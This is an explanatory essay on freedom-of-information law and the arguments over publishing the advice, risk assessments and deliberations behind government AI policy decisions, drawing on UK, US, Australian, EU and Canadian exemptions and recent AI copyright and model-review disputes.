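# Public access to the deliberations behind national AI policy decisions

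## Advice, risk assessments and the laws that govern access to them

Public access to the deliberations behind national AI policy means access to the papers that officials and ministers write, receive and argue over before a government decides how to regulate, test or promote artificial intelligence. The resulting policy is public, but governments often withhold the analysis behind it or release it years later with passages blacked out. Most democracies have a freedom of information law (the European Union's version covers "access to documents") that gives people a right to obtain government records, with exemptions that let governments withhold some of them. Nearly all of these laws include an exemption for internal advice.

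Deliberative records are documents made while a government is forming a policy. Supporters of publishing them hold that outsiders cannot check a government's judgement about AI risk without seeing the evidence it used and the options it rejected. Supporters of confidentiality fear that officials who expect publication may give less frank advice or write less down, which is known as a chilling effect. Some of the evidence on AI risk also comes from intelligence agencies and AI developers, which expect it to stay private. How far secrecy weakens scrutiny depends on which records a government withholds and under which rules.

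### The records that a decision leaves behind

*Peter Stead v Information Commissioner* (2026), a First-tier Tribunal ruling on one man's attempt to obtain papers from the UK government's Intellectual Property Office (IPO), describes a decision about AI and copyright. The IPO had proposed a new exception to copyright and database law that would have allowed text and data mining for any purpose. Developers use this computer analysis of large datasets to train AI. In February 2023 the responsible minister said the government would not go ahead, citing the responses to its consultation.

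Officials working on an AI policy question usually begin with an options paper, which sets out the choices and their likely costs. For copyright, the choices might range from leaving the law alone, through a licensing scheme, to an exception for every purpose. Officials may also prepare a risk assessment, which analyses how likely and how severe particular harms are. For copyright, the harm would be lost income for writers and musicians. For a rule on testing the most capable AI models, it might be a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Government lawyers then advise on whether each option is compatible with existing law and treaties.

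Meanwhile officials meet companies, campaigners and other governments, and keep notes of the meetings. The IPO held such notes, including two documents about meetings with other countries or international organisations. When officials have settled on a recommendation, they send the minister a brief, typically a few pages that set out the choice and then the arguments. If the question affects several departments, the minister may take a paper to Cabinet, the meeting of senior ministers. Cabinet confidentiality protects that paper and the discussion of it, so that ministers can disagree in private and defend the outcome together in public.

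These documents all go through drafts, with colleagues' comments in the margins, and the drafting continues up to the announcement. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *'BBK' and the Minister for Aged Care and Seniors* (2026) describes a recent Australian dispute that was only about wording a minister's staff had left out of a reply to a journalist.

The same test result may appear in full in a technical report, as a paragraph in the risk assessment and as half a sentence in the minister's brief. Access laws treat these documents differently, so a person who cannot get the brief may still get the report.

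### How an access request works

An access request is a formal demand for records under one of these laws, and it must be specific enough for officials to find the records. On 12 March 2025, Peter Stead asked the IPO for everything it held, on official or private devices, that contained the phrase "Copyright and Database Exception" and dated from the two months before the government dropped the plan.

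When officials search for records, there can be disputes over what counts as one. The European Parliament's *Report on public access to documents* (2026) describes how the European Commission told a journalist that it held no text messages between its president and the drug company Pfizer. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled that decision because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have the messages. Under Britain's *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, a public body may also refuse a request if it estimates that answering would cost more than a set limit.

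The British Act gives a public body 20 working days to answer, with more time if it needs to weigh the public interest. The US Freedom of Information Act, in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, gives agencies 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and the records may follow later. EU institutions have 15 working days.

Officials may release the information in full, refuse the request, or redact (black out) the exempt passages and release the rest. A British body that refuses must name the exemption and explain why it applies. A US agency must mark on the released pages how much it has deleted and under which exemption. In some cases, especially those involving security, a British body may decline even to confirm that it holds the information. The IPO gave Stead some documents with the names of junior staff and of people from outside organisations blacked out,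 and withheld the two documents about international meetings.

A dissatisfied requester normally asks the same body to reconsider. Australia's Freedom of Information Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) requires a different official to make a fresh decision within 30 days, and if none is made in time, the refusal is treated as confirmed. In the United States, the requester appeals to the head of the agency. In the EU, the requester files a "confirmatory application", which often works. The Commission gave full or partial access at this stage in 51 per cent of cases in 2022, 85 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2024. The European Parliament committee behind the report took these figures as a sign that the Commission does not assess first requests thoroughly. Partial access can mean only one extra paragraph, which weakens this evidence, but requesters who give up after the first refusal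 often miss material they could have obtained.

After that the case leaves the government's hands, and the systems diverge:

- In Britain the requester complains to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order release. Either side may appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can review the facts and substitute its own decision. A Cabinet minister or the Attorney General can override an order against a government department by signing a certificate and laying it before Parliament, though a 2015 Supreme Court ruling narrowed this power.
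- Australia also has an Information Commissioner, whom a requester can approach directly without an internal review. Appeals go to a tribunal, and points of law to the Federal Court. Outsiders have rights here too: a company whose business information is in a record can challenge a decision to *release* it.
- The United States has no commissioner with power to order release. The Office of Government Information Services offers mediation, and the requester can sue in a federal district court. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the records in private, and the agency bears the burden of justifying what it withheld, usually with the help of a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. An agency that misses its deadline loses the right to insist on an internal appeal first.
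- In the EU the requester can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates and recommends, or ask the General Court to annul the refusal.

Stead went through most of the British appeals process. The IPO confirmed its refusal in May 2025, and the Commissioner sided with the IPO in July. The Tribunal read the withheld documents in a closed file and dismissed his appeal in April 2026, thirteen months after his request. However, on an earlier request of his covering October 2021 to November 2022, the Commissioner had ordered the IPO to release some of the policy papers it was withholding.

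### How five laws treat internal advice

The outcome at each of these stages depends on the wording of the exemption, especially on whether it includes a harm test, a public-interest test or a time limit. A harm test requires the government to show that release would cause, or would be likely to cause, some particular damage. A public-interest test requires it to weigh the benefit of release against the harm. A time limit ends the protection after a set number of years.

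| Provision | What it protects | Harm test | Public-interest test | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Exemption 5 | Memoranda and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, including deliberation and lawyers' advice | Yes, since 2016: the agency must reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects | No | 25 years for deliberative material; none for lawyers' advice |
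| UK, section 35 | Information relating to the making of government policy, communications between ministers, or the Law Officers' advice | No | Yes | 20 years; background statistics lose protection once the government decides |
| UK, section 36 | Other information whose release would inhibit frank advice or damage the conduct of public affairs | Yes, in the reasonable opinion of a minister or other "qualified person" | Yes | 20 years |
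| Australia, section 47C | Opinion, advice, recommendation, consultation and deliberation | No separate test | Yes: release unless it would be contrary to the public interest | None in the section; archives law opens most records after 20 years |
| Australia, section 34 | Cabinet submissions, Cabinet records and related briefs | No | No | None in the section; 20 years under archives law, 30 for Cabinet notebooks |
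| EU, Article 4(3) of Regulation 1049/2001 | Internal documents before a decision; internal opinions after it as well | Yes: release must "seriously undermine" decision-making | Yes: an overriding public interest defeats the exemption | 30 years at most |
| Canada, section 21 | Advice, recommendations, and accounts of consultations or deliberations | No | No, but officials may choose to release | 20 years |
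| Canada, section 69 | Cabinet confidences, which fall outside the Act altogether | No | No | 20 years; discussion papers open once the decision is public, or four years after it |

The American exemption for advice has changed most. The Department of Justice had long urged agencies to withhold advice only where they could foresee harm, and the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 made that policy law. The same Act introduced the 25-year limit on the exemption's protection for advice. In guidance from the 1990s, the Department had noted that an advisory paper could keep its protection long after the decision, "potentially, forever". The exemption has never covered working law, meaning a rule or position that an agency has adopted and applies.

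Section 35 of the British Act and section 21 of the Canadian Act each exempt a class of records, so an official only has to show that a document belongs to that class. In a case published by The National Archives, the Cabinet Office refused a request in July 2019 on the grounds that the information "relates to the formulation or development of government policy". At that stage, it did not need to claim that disclosure would cause harm.

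Officials must do more to rely on an exemption that depends on harm. British tribunals use a three-step test from *Hogan v Information Commissioner*, which the First-tier Tribunal applied to the IPO's papers. The public body must identify the interest that the exemption protects, show a causal link between release and a harm that is "real, actual or of substance", and show that the harm is either more likely than not or at least a real and significant risk. Section 36 is less strict, because it accepts the reasonable opinion of a "qualified person", who for a government department is any minister, in place of proof. The EU wording is among the more demanding, because the damage to decision-making must be serious.

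The distinction matters less where a public-interest test follows. Under section 35, the department must still show that the case for secrecy outweighs the case for release, so belonging to the class is not enough to keep a document secret. Australia has exemptions with and without such a test in one statute. An agency claiming section 47C must consider the particular document and release it unless release would be contrary to the public interest. *Part 6 Conditional Exemptions* (2024), official guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), rules out refusing a whole category of papers on that ground. Section 34, on Cabinet papers, belongs to a group of exemptions with no public-interest test, so a document that meets its criteria is exempt (OAIC, 2019).

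In the Australian media-reply dispute, the Freedom of Information Commissioner agreed in August 2026 that the unused wording was deliberative, but weighed the arguments and decided in favour of release. The minister had argued that release would make staff less candid. The Commissioner said such a claim generally needs special and specific circumstances, and found none. As Sparke Helmore notes, the starting assumption is that public servants owe ministers frank advice whether or not the public will read it. A Canadian official could have relied on section 21 to withhold the same drafts without making any argument about candour.

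### Facts, opinions and the risk assessment

Facts are usually easier to obtain than opinions, because the advice exemption is meant to let officials argue candidly, and they need less protection to report facts. Once the British government has taken a decision, section 35 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* no longer protects the statistics that informed it as policy material. For other factual background, anyone weighing the public interest must give particular regard to the case for disclosure. US agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part, and American courts have generally treated facts as outside the protection for deliberation.

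Australia's rule goes furthest in limiting the exemption for deliberative material. Section 47C does not exempt "purely factual material" or reports by scientific or technical experts, inside or outside the agency, even where those experts express opinions on technical matters. The OAIC adds that a paper is not deliberative merely because a policy team holds it.

Risk assessments are hard to classify because they mix facts, expert opinion and advice. Suppose a government laboratory reports that an AI model completed a certain share of a set of hacking tasks. That result is a fact, the laboratory's estimate that criminals will soon benefit from the model is expert opinion, and a proposal to delay the model's release is advice. If the laboratory puts the result and the estimate in a technical report, Australia's section 47C would probably protect neither. A Canadian official could plausibly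 treat the estimate as advice and withhold it along with the proposal. The same analysis may therefore be available in one country and withheld in another, and within one country its release may depend on whether it appears in a laboratory report or a minister's brief. Officials can also argue that a selection of facts reveals the recommendation it supports. Even material not protected as advice may be withheld, because AI risk assessments often contain information that other exemptions cover.

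### Security, foreign relations and commercial confidence

National security exemptions leave the most to the government's own judgement. US Exemption 1 covers material that officials have properly classified under a presidential order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. In Britain, section 24 applies where withholding information is "required for the purpose of safeguarding national security". A Cabinet minister or a senior law officer can certify that this is the case, and the Tribunal can quash the certificate only if the minister lacked reasonable grounds. Section 24 is subject to a public-interest test, but section 23, which covers information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies and certain other security bodies, is not.

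Under section 27, a body may withhold information if releasing it would be likely to damage relations with another state or an international organisation, or if a foreign government supplied it in confidence. The IPO relied on the first ground, telling the Commissioner that intellectual property is an important part of trade negotiations, that those talks always remain confidential, and that release would undermine trust. The First-tier Tribunal accepted this, partly because case law requires it to give weight to the government's diplomatic experience, which its own members are unlikely to share. It also found that the public interest in the two documents had been stronger before the government abandoned the AI policy they concerned, and they remained closed.

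Commercial exemptions matter because much of what governments know about advanced AI comes from the companies that make it. US Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has obtained from someone else. In Britain, section 43 covers trade secrets and commercial harm, and requires a public-interest test. Section 41 covers information obtained from outside the public body if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which someone could sue, and the Act requires no public-interest test for it. An AI developer that hands over test results under a confidentiality agreement would naturally prefer section 41. Australia similarly requires a public-interest test for ordinary business information but not for trade secrets.

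### How papers come out without a request

Governments publish some records without being asked, a practice known as proactive release, and legislation sometimes requires it. US agencies must put online any released record that people have requested three or more times, and Australian agencies must publish the operational information they use in making decisions. EU institutions keep public registers of documents. The register of the Council, where the member states' governments meet, listed more than 527,000 documents by the end of 2024, over 72 per cent of them open to the public, according to the European Parliament. But the Parliament's committee complained that EU institutions do not publish many of their legislative papers, so people cannot request documents they do not know exist.

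Legislatures have their own powers to obtain documents. The exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act do not authorize withholding information from Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises Congress, points out that this does not settle whether the president can refuse on other grounds, such as executive privilege. Australia's Senate can order ministers to produce papers. Members may read documents obtained in this way without the public ever seeing them.

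Public inquiries, usually set up after something has gone wrong, can obtain more than a private requester can. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, the chair of a British inquiry can compel witnesses to hand over documents, including advice that a department would have refused to release. Public access to those documents then depends mainly on the inquiry, because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts documents that a body holds only because someone gave them to an inquiry.

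Leaks are not subject to any statutory test. An official who passes an options paper to a journalist chooses which document to release and when, and risks dismissal or prosecution. EU law protects people who report breaches of EU law, but a paper showing that ministers rejected sound advice on AI risk may not reveal any breach. If another department replied to the leaked paper, readers who want to see that reply still have to request it under the access laws.

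## The case for publishing advice and analysis

Freedom of information requests, inquiries and leaks reveal parts of a government's reasoning, often long after the decision. Advocates of openness think governments should routinely publish their analysis and justify whatever they withhold, an argument much older than freedom of information laws.

### Bentham, Kant and the duty to give reasons

In 1791 the English jurist Jeremy Bentham wrote a chapter on publicity for an essay on how political assemblies should work, now in the *Works of Jeremy Bentham*. According to Novak (2025), he argued that open debate compels members of parliament to do their duty, so people trust them and accept the laws they make. Bentham later extended the idea to every official. Tyler, in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy*, describes what Bentham called the Public Opinion Tribunal, which consists of anyone,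 anywhere, who takes an interest in what officials do. The Tribunal has no organisation, and its only immediate power is publicity, so Bentham wanted a constitution that obliged officials to produce the information it needs. He accepted limits on free expression where national security was at stake, but he wanted independent scrutiny to stop governments using security laws to silence critics.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test is hypothetical, so a government can pass it without publishing anything. Police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia without defeating its purpose, but they can openly defend the principle of raiding without warning. The same reasoning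 helps to separate good grounds for secrecy about AI from bad ones. A government could announce that it withholds test results that would help an attacker, but announcing that it withholds risk assessments that would embarrass a minister would provoke the criticism it hoped to avoid.

A government can get around Kant's test by wording its principle so vaguely that it justifies almost any secret. As a practical remedy, the philosopher David Luban suggested that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make publicity more likely.

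The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that leaders have a duty to justify their decisions in terms citizens can understand, and to answer the arguments citizens make in reply. On technical questions, they think people may rely on experts if the experts explain the basis of their conclusions in plain terms and citizens have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a good record or a system in which experts check one another. They accept secret evidence if the government has good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. The legal scholar Staszewski (2009) argues in *Reason-Giving and Accountability* that officials should have to give a reasoned explanation for each policy choice, as a way of holding them accountable.

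### The argument in steps

Put as premises, the case for publication runs as follows:

1. A government owes its reasons to the people whom its decisions bind.
2. The reasons that a government announces can differ from the reasons on which it acted.
3. Outsiders catch errors that insiders miss.
4. So a government should publish the analysis behind a decision unless it can show that publication would cause a specific harm.

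The duty to give reasons does not by itself entitle anyone to a document, since a minister can meet it with a clear public statement. Documents matter because that statement may be incomplete or false, and readers cannot tell from the statement alone. The British minister who dropped the copyright exception for AI training in 2023 cited the response to the consultation as the reason. Only the policy papers could show whether anything else mattered as much. Gutmann and Thompson discuss a more serious case, the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration defended it partly with secret intelligence that citizens could not assess at the time, and critics later found the stated reasons inadequate. Gutmann and Thompson think an earlier challenge would have served democracy better, though they doubt that more debate would have prevented the war.

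Supporters' best example for the claim that publication helps outsiders find errors is a health plan in the US state of Oregon. In the early 1990s the state had to decide which treatments to fund for poor residents, and a state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit. Capping a tooth ranked well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry the commission held community meetings and produced a revised list, which most observers thought better. When legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they found more money. The public could object because it could see the ranking. However, the objections were mostly about fairness and priorities, which anyone can judge, so the example is weaker evidence that outsiders would find a technical flaw in an assessment of an AI model.

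Some officials would answer that the public is not competent to judge such material. Luban replies that this matters only if the leaders are more competent, which depends on how a country selects them. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought publicity useful even when the public is ignorant, because people who know they must account for their conduct make sure they can defend it. In AI policy, advocates can add that a few qualified readers are enough, as long as the government listens to them.

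The conclusion places the burden of proof on the government, as a harm test does but Canada's section 21 does not. Defenders of confidentiality dispute the standard of proof because they fear that officials will become less frank over the years, and a department can seldom trace that to the release of one document. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still reject the demand for proof of a *specific* harm.

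### Why advocates treat AI as a special case

Much of the recent argument concerns a framework for reviewing certain powerful AI models before release, which the White House completed on 1 August 2026. A month later, the advocacy group Protect Democracy said in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the government had not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies taking part or its legal basis. The group is a party to the dispute, having sued to enforce an access request, but journalists also reported that very few people had seen the text.

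One of Protect Democracy's objections is that no technical experts outside the executive branch can check the review process. AI companies, universities and independent testing groups employ people who understand how advanced models fail, and a government that consults only a few of them in confidence misses the others' criticism.

The companies that the policy affects may also know far more about it than the public does. According to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller firms and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the text, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Once the largest companies have had a preview, a government has much less reason to withhold the text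 for fear of tipping off the companies it supervises.

Decisions on AI can also come quickly. President Trump signed the order behind the framework in June, and officials finished it by 1 August. They acted without new legislation, so Congress had no bill to debate, and a debate might have revealed the reasons. The British request for papers on AI and copyright took thirteen months to reach a tribunal decision. A US request that took as long would be decided too late to influence the first reviews under such a framework.

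Finally, a mistake could do serious harm. If officials clear a model that helps criminals break into hospital systems, amending the policy would not undo the damage, so catching the error beforehand matters more. But high stakes also make it riskier to publish dangerous information, so they strengthen the case for openness mainly where the analysis would not itself help an attacker.

### Rule, evidence and advice

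Calls for "transparency" in AI policy often conflate three demands: that the government publish the final rule, the evidence behind it, and the advice officials gave. *The Transparency Tax* (2018), an American law article, similarly distinguishes between openness about a law's obligations, the reasons for them, and the people behind them, each of which has its own drawbacks.

The case for publication is strongest for the rule itself. For AI review, the rule would include the criteria that officials apply to a model and what happens if the model does not meet them. Companies cannot comply with or contest a standard they have not seen, and voters cannot judge it. The government has already decided, so it has much less deliberation to protect. It could still withhold the exact test questions, since developers might use them to train a model to pass. The White House could reply that its framework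 is voluntary. Protect Democracy says that in practice the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products. People outside the process cannot settle that disagreement without reading the framework, which is a reason to publish it.

Evidence includes test results, risk assessments and cost estimates. The argument from error correction applies most directly here, because nobody can find a flaw in a test if they know only that the model passed. Publication can do harm, since a risk assessment may describe a method of attack or a company's trade secrets. Officials can often black out those passages and release the rest, and Australia's disclosure exemption for advice already does not cover factual material or expert technical reports. Redaction works less well when the dangerous detail is the main finding.

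The case for publishing advice is weaker. Ministers owe the public reasons, but they can give them in full without disclosing which official favoured which option. Once outsiders have the evidence and a list of the options, knowing that a deputy director preferred a licensing scheme will seldom help them find a mistake. Publishing advice also exposes frank officials the most. Advice can still matter a great deal when a minister's announced reasons differ from the actual ones. If a minister says that experts raised no serious concerns about a model, the brief may be the only record that shows otherwise. This supports releasing advice when there is reason to doubt the public account, or when ministers ignored advice that turned out to be right. It gives less support to publishing every brief as officials write it.

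### Posturing and unequal use

Openness may also change what people say. The social theorist Jon Elster thought the change was mostly for the better and called it "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Speakers in front of an audience have to appeal to the public interest, even if they don't mean it. They then find it awkward to abandon the principle when it becomes inconvenient, and may come to believe in it.

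Others describe less welcome effects of publicity. James Madison, a delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, said that its members could change their minds because they met in secret, whereas public commitments would have held them to their first positions. The political theorist Simone Chambers argues that publicity favours shallow or manipulative reasons. The political scientist Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private, the opposite of what Elster's account would predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against generalising too far from such results, and lobbyists are paid to represent an interest, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of civil servants.

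Most of this concerns people debating in front of an audience. Elster himself recommended private discussion in committee followed by public debate, so that any deal has to be defended publicly. A government could do something similar by letting officials argue in private and publishing the evidence with the decision. Officials who expect publication might still leave doubts out of a risk assessment, and how often they do is a question for research on frankness.

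The American law professor David Pozen raises a more practical difficulty in *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018). The reformers who campaigned for the US Freedom of Information Act in the 1960s and 1970s expected it to help journalists and public interest groups against well-connected insiders. Pozen argues that it has largely failed to do so, and that good evidence that it has improved governance is "slim to nonexistent". At agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, commercial requesters file more than two-thirds of the requests. Regulated firms use the records and the threat of a lawsuit to slow regulators down. Judges, meanwhile, have rarely challenged national security agencies that refuse requests, so the law places the greatest burden on agencies that were already comparatively open.

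This could happen with AI. A civilian body that tests models could spend its specialists' time answering requests from developers' lawyers, while an intelligence agency studying the same models releases almost nothing.

Advocates have several answers. The political scientist Gregory Michener argues that most effects of transparency are indirect and slow, and that standard methods cannot measure them. That may explain why evidence of benefits is scarce, but it is not evidence that they exist. Request counts are also a rough guide to public value, since one journalist's request can matter more than a thousand from data brokers. Pozen's criticism applies mainly to systems that release records on request. Proactive release gives everyone the same document at the same time, including the smaller AI developers whom the White House left out of its preview, though a company could still use a published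 risk assessment to fight a restriction in court. Pozen does not propose a return to secrecy. According to *The Changing Meaning of Transparency* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), he wants governments to treat transparency as one regulatory tool and to back it with stronger enforcement and funding.

The case for publishing the evidence on AI, and especially the advice, depends on how governments and readers behave. Qualified outsiders have to read what the government releases and point out mistakes while officials can still change course. The papers have to contain enough information to judge the decision, and governments' private reasons have to differ from their public ones often enough to make comparing them worthwhile. Officials have to be able to identify and remove dangerous passages while leaving enough of the document to be useful. If publication makes advice less frank, the harm from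 that has to be smaller than the benefit of readers catching errors.

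## The case for keeping advice confidential

Many defenders of confidentiality agree that a government owes the public an explanation of its decisions. They want to keep the earlier discussions among officials and ministers private, because they fear that people will be less frank if their advice may be published. They argue that outsiders cannot see this harm, because nobody can request a warning that an official decided not to write down.

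### Candour and the duty to be candid

American courts have set out the reasoning in detail. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1975), the retailer Sears sought memoranda in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces US labour law, told the board's regional offices whether to act on charges of unfair practices. The Supreme Court said that internal advice is exempt from disclosure to prevent harm to the quality of agencies' decisions, so an official's embarrassment matters only if it makes later decisions worse. In *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Court reasoned that officials will not speak candidly to one another if any remark might become "front page news". It treated this as obvious and cited earlier cases rather than evidence.

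The Department of Justice gives two more reasons in its guide to the exemption. Release could expose proposals before an agency adopts them, and it could confuse the public by revealing reasons the agency did not act on in the end. The worry about confusion is less persuasive, because an agency can state which reasons it relied on, and readers may want the papers to check that statement.

Critics of the candour argument reply that officials have to be frank anyway. Australia's Freedom of Information Commissioner made this argument in the dispute over a minister's media reply. In *Section 35*, its guidance on policy papers, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects civil servants to be impartial and robust, and adds that they have known since the British Act took effect in 2005 that nobody can guarantee them confidentiality. In a 2008 case described in the ICO's *The public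 interest test*, a tribunal trusted Scotland Office officials to show "sufficient courage and independence" under public scrutiny. The ICO also thinks the prospect of publication might improve advice.

Defenders of confidentiality can answer that a duty to give frank advice is hard to enforce when officials breach it quietly. An official who thinks a plan is dangerous may write that it "merits further consideration", and no disciplinary process will detect the understatement. Officials who expect the public to read their advice may also check their figures more carefully but leave out hunches they cannot yet support.

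The duty also binds only the person who gives advice, and a minister can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The ICO accepts a version of this argument for legal advice, since professional rules oblige lawyers to advise fully but a department that fears disclosure may not consult them. In 2026, according to Sparke Helmore's *Kline and the Registrar Administrative Review Tribunal*, an Australian tribunal refused access to a tribunal member's draft reasons and exchanges with an assistant, partly because release might discourage members from seeking such help. The tribunal was ruling on its own predecessor's papers, and drafts of a legal judgment are a special case. Still, a minister who wants to promote AI could well prefer not to commission a risk assessment that the government would have to publish. A legal requirement to carry out the assessment would remove that choice, but most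 policy advice is voluntary.

Some departments argue that openness makes officials keep less detailed records. The ICO gives this argument little if any weight, because a department that tolerates poor records is responsible for the result. The ICO is right about who is to blame, but if officials cleared an AI model that later caused harm, investigators would still have less evidence of how the decision was made.

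Regulators and defenders of confidentiality disagree most over how to measure the harm from disclosure. The ICO tells departments to argue from the contents of the particular document, and rejects the claim that one release makes release routine. Under Department of Justice guidance, American officials must likewise ask whether releasing that information at that time "would actually inhibit candor". Defenders think officials respond to the general likelihood of publication, which depends on the combined effect of many rulings. If they are right, a series of individually reasonable releases could do damage that would not be visible in any single case. But the same argument would justify withholding every document, including harmless ones, so it needs support from research on how officials behave.

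### Room to think

British tribunals distinguish the chilling effect from the need for a "safe space", which protects ongoing discussions from interference and distraction. The argument for a safe space applies even if officials would speak just as frankly in public. In a 2007 case about meetings on a school funding crisis, the Information Tribunal said that ministers and officials need time to explore "safe and radical options alike" without "lurid headlines" that present a passing idea as agreed policy.

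Early release of an AI options paper could lead to headlines about policies that nobody had proposed. Officials might include a ban on releasing the most capable models for anyone to download, mainly so that the minister can see why they advise against it. If the paper came out while the minister was still deciding, developers and investors might react as if the ban were planned, and the minister would spend that time denying it. Critics of confidentiality could object that outsiders can influence a decision only while it is open. Defenders would answer that the government can publish a consultation paper when its options are ready and keep the earlier notes private. That answer is fair where a consultation takes place and includes the options that officials took seriously.

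The argument does not cover everything written while a policy is still being developed. In a case about drafts of a plan to reduce childhood obesity, the British health department argued that release should be highly unlikely during development. The First-tier Tribunal rejected this claim because it would keep harmless material secret, and the Upper Tribunal agreed in 2020. The public interest favoured releasing passages on measures in the published plan, but passages on measures still under development stayed confidential.

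Political theorists add that people reason better without an audience. Kogelmann (2021), in *Open versus Closed Deliberation*, a chapter of *Secret Government*, argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors if the process has the right structure. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous and sympathetic review of the book, asks readers to imagine a difficult work meeting on national television, where few people would ask what an unfamiliar word meant, suggest an odd idea or admit that a colleague had changed their mind.

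Simone Chambers thinks publicity encourages shallow or manipulative argument. In her view, people deliberating in private can test each other's claims more thoroughly, but they may settle for reasons that serve only those present. The American constitutional convention of 1787 illustrates both effects. Its delegates could revise their positions in private, but according to the review, the slave states offered no justification for slavery and threatened not to join.

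Kogelmann therefore attaches two conditions. Members must afterwards publish statements that explain, justify and criticise the decision, much as two of the delegates, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, defended the new constitution in the *Federalist Papers*. The body must also contain a wide enough range of interests, which he would secure through proportional representation. He prefers such statements to delayed transcripts, partly because of evidence from the US central bank that transcripts made members less willing to dissent. He concedes that participants could still lie about having considered an opposing view, so ensuring that such views are considered depends heavily on the range of members.

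His argument concerns legislatures, and much government advice on AI would not meet his conditions. A team from one ministry and a few invited companies may include nobody who speaks for the people a policy could harm. Cabinet ministers cannot publicly criticise a decision they have made together. His theory supports private discussion followed by open dissent, which is much more openness than most governments now offer.

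### A civil service that can serve the next minister

In countries such as Britain and Australia, the same officials serve governments of different parties. An official who advises against subsidising AI data centres may later have to run the subsidy scheme, and after an election may work for a minister who campaigned to abolish it. Defenders of confidentiality fear that publishing her advice would identify her with one side. Companies applying to the scheme might doubt that she would treat them fairly, and the opposition could quote her against her own minister. Ministers might then choose advisers for their loyalty, and the next government would inherit people it did not trust.

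The ICO recognises these risks, including the risk that attention on officials would weaken ministers' accountability. It usually gives them little weight, because officials should not be easily deterred from doing their jobs. It does not count the personal effect on an official under this exemption, because the rules on personal data cover that.

Blacking out names partly addresses the concern that ministers will lose trust in officials whose advice is published. It works less well in a specialised field, where everyone may know who runs the only team that tests AI models. But publication need not damage trust, since a minister from another party can see a well-argued objection to the old policy as evidence of competence. Protecting officials' neutrality is also a weaker reason for secrecy in the United States, where presidents appoint and replace the top officials of most agencies.

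The ICO protects ministers' disagreements much more strongly than officials' advice. If a paper reveals an individual minister's view, collective responsibility always carries significant weight against disclosure. That weight does not fall just because the government has made its decision, since ministers must go on defending the agreed position together, but it may fall once the minister leaves politics. A letter in which one minister warned another about AI risk could therefore be harder to obtain than an official's brief making the same point.

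### Uncertain estimates of AI risk

In *When to Assert the Deliberative Privilege Under FOIA Exemption Five* (1979), the Department of Justice gave American agencies twelve factors for judging when releasing a document would do harm. Its examples ranged from a 25-year-old memorandum on how often to clean the office typewriters, at the low end of harm, to a current staff paper on funding abortions for poor women, at the high end. Several of the factors fit advice on AI risk. The subject may be inflammatory, powerful businesses may want to reward or punish advisers, and a complicated technical paper may contain one "striking or sensational" detail that reports would distort.

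An analyst might estimate a one in 200 chance that a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. A newspaper could leave out the number and report that the government fears an AI plague. If the analyst expects that, she may omit the scenario next time or describe it so vaguely that the minister misses it. Unlikely disasters are among the most important things for a risk assessment to record, and confidentiality could make assessments more honest.

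An adviser's estimates also change quickly. New tests may show that the model is less useful to the amateur than she thought, or that a cheap modification makes it more useful. If her advice is confidential, she can revise the figure without having to explain the change to a hostile audience. Weather forecasters publish uncertain estimates and revise them daily, but people can judge them by their long records, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

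Officials also face pressure from inside government, which weakens this argument. If the minister wants to attract AI companies, the analyst may fear her superiors more than the press and lower the estimate to suit them. Confidentiality would then prevent outside experts from pointing out the distortion. Whether it makes an assessment more honest depends on which pressure is stronger, and that probably varies with the government's enthusiasm for AI.

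The 1979 checklist also allows for a "warming" effect, where an author would welcome publication. An official who believes superiors are ignoring a serious danger may write more forcefully if she knows the public will eventually read the paper. Confidentiality helps officials who fear bad press much more than those who fear being ignored.

Another argument is that secrecy protects officials from lobbying. Kogelmann thinks legislators should vote by secret ballot because an interest group will not pay for a vote it cannot verify. An AI developer cannot punish an adviser if it does not know who recommended delaying its product. But Kogelmann's scheme depends on keeping all interest groups equally uninformed. The White House gave selected technology companies a preview of its framework for reviewing AI models, and that kind of secrecy mainly keeps their critics and smaller competitors uninformed.

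### The limits that defenders accept

Few serious defenders of confidentiality claim a general right to secrecy. Bruno (2017) argues in the Harvard dissertation *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* that duties of openness can coexist with qualified permissions to act in private. Chambers told the American news site IVN that people who deliberate in private must be ready to justify doing so.

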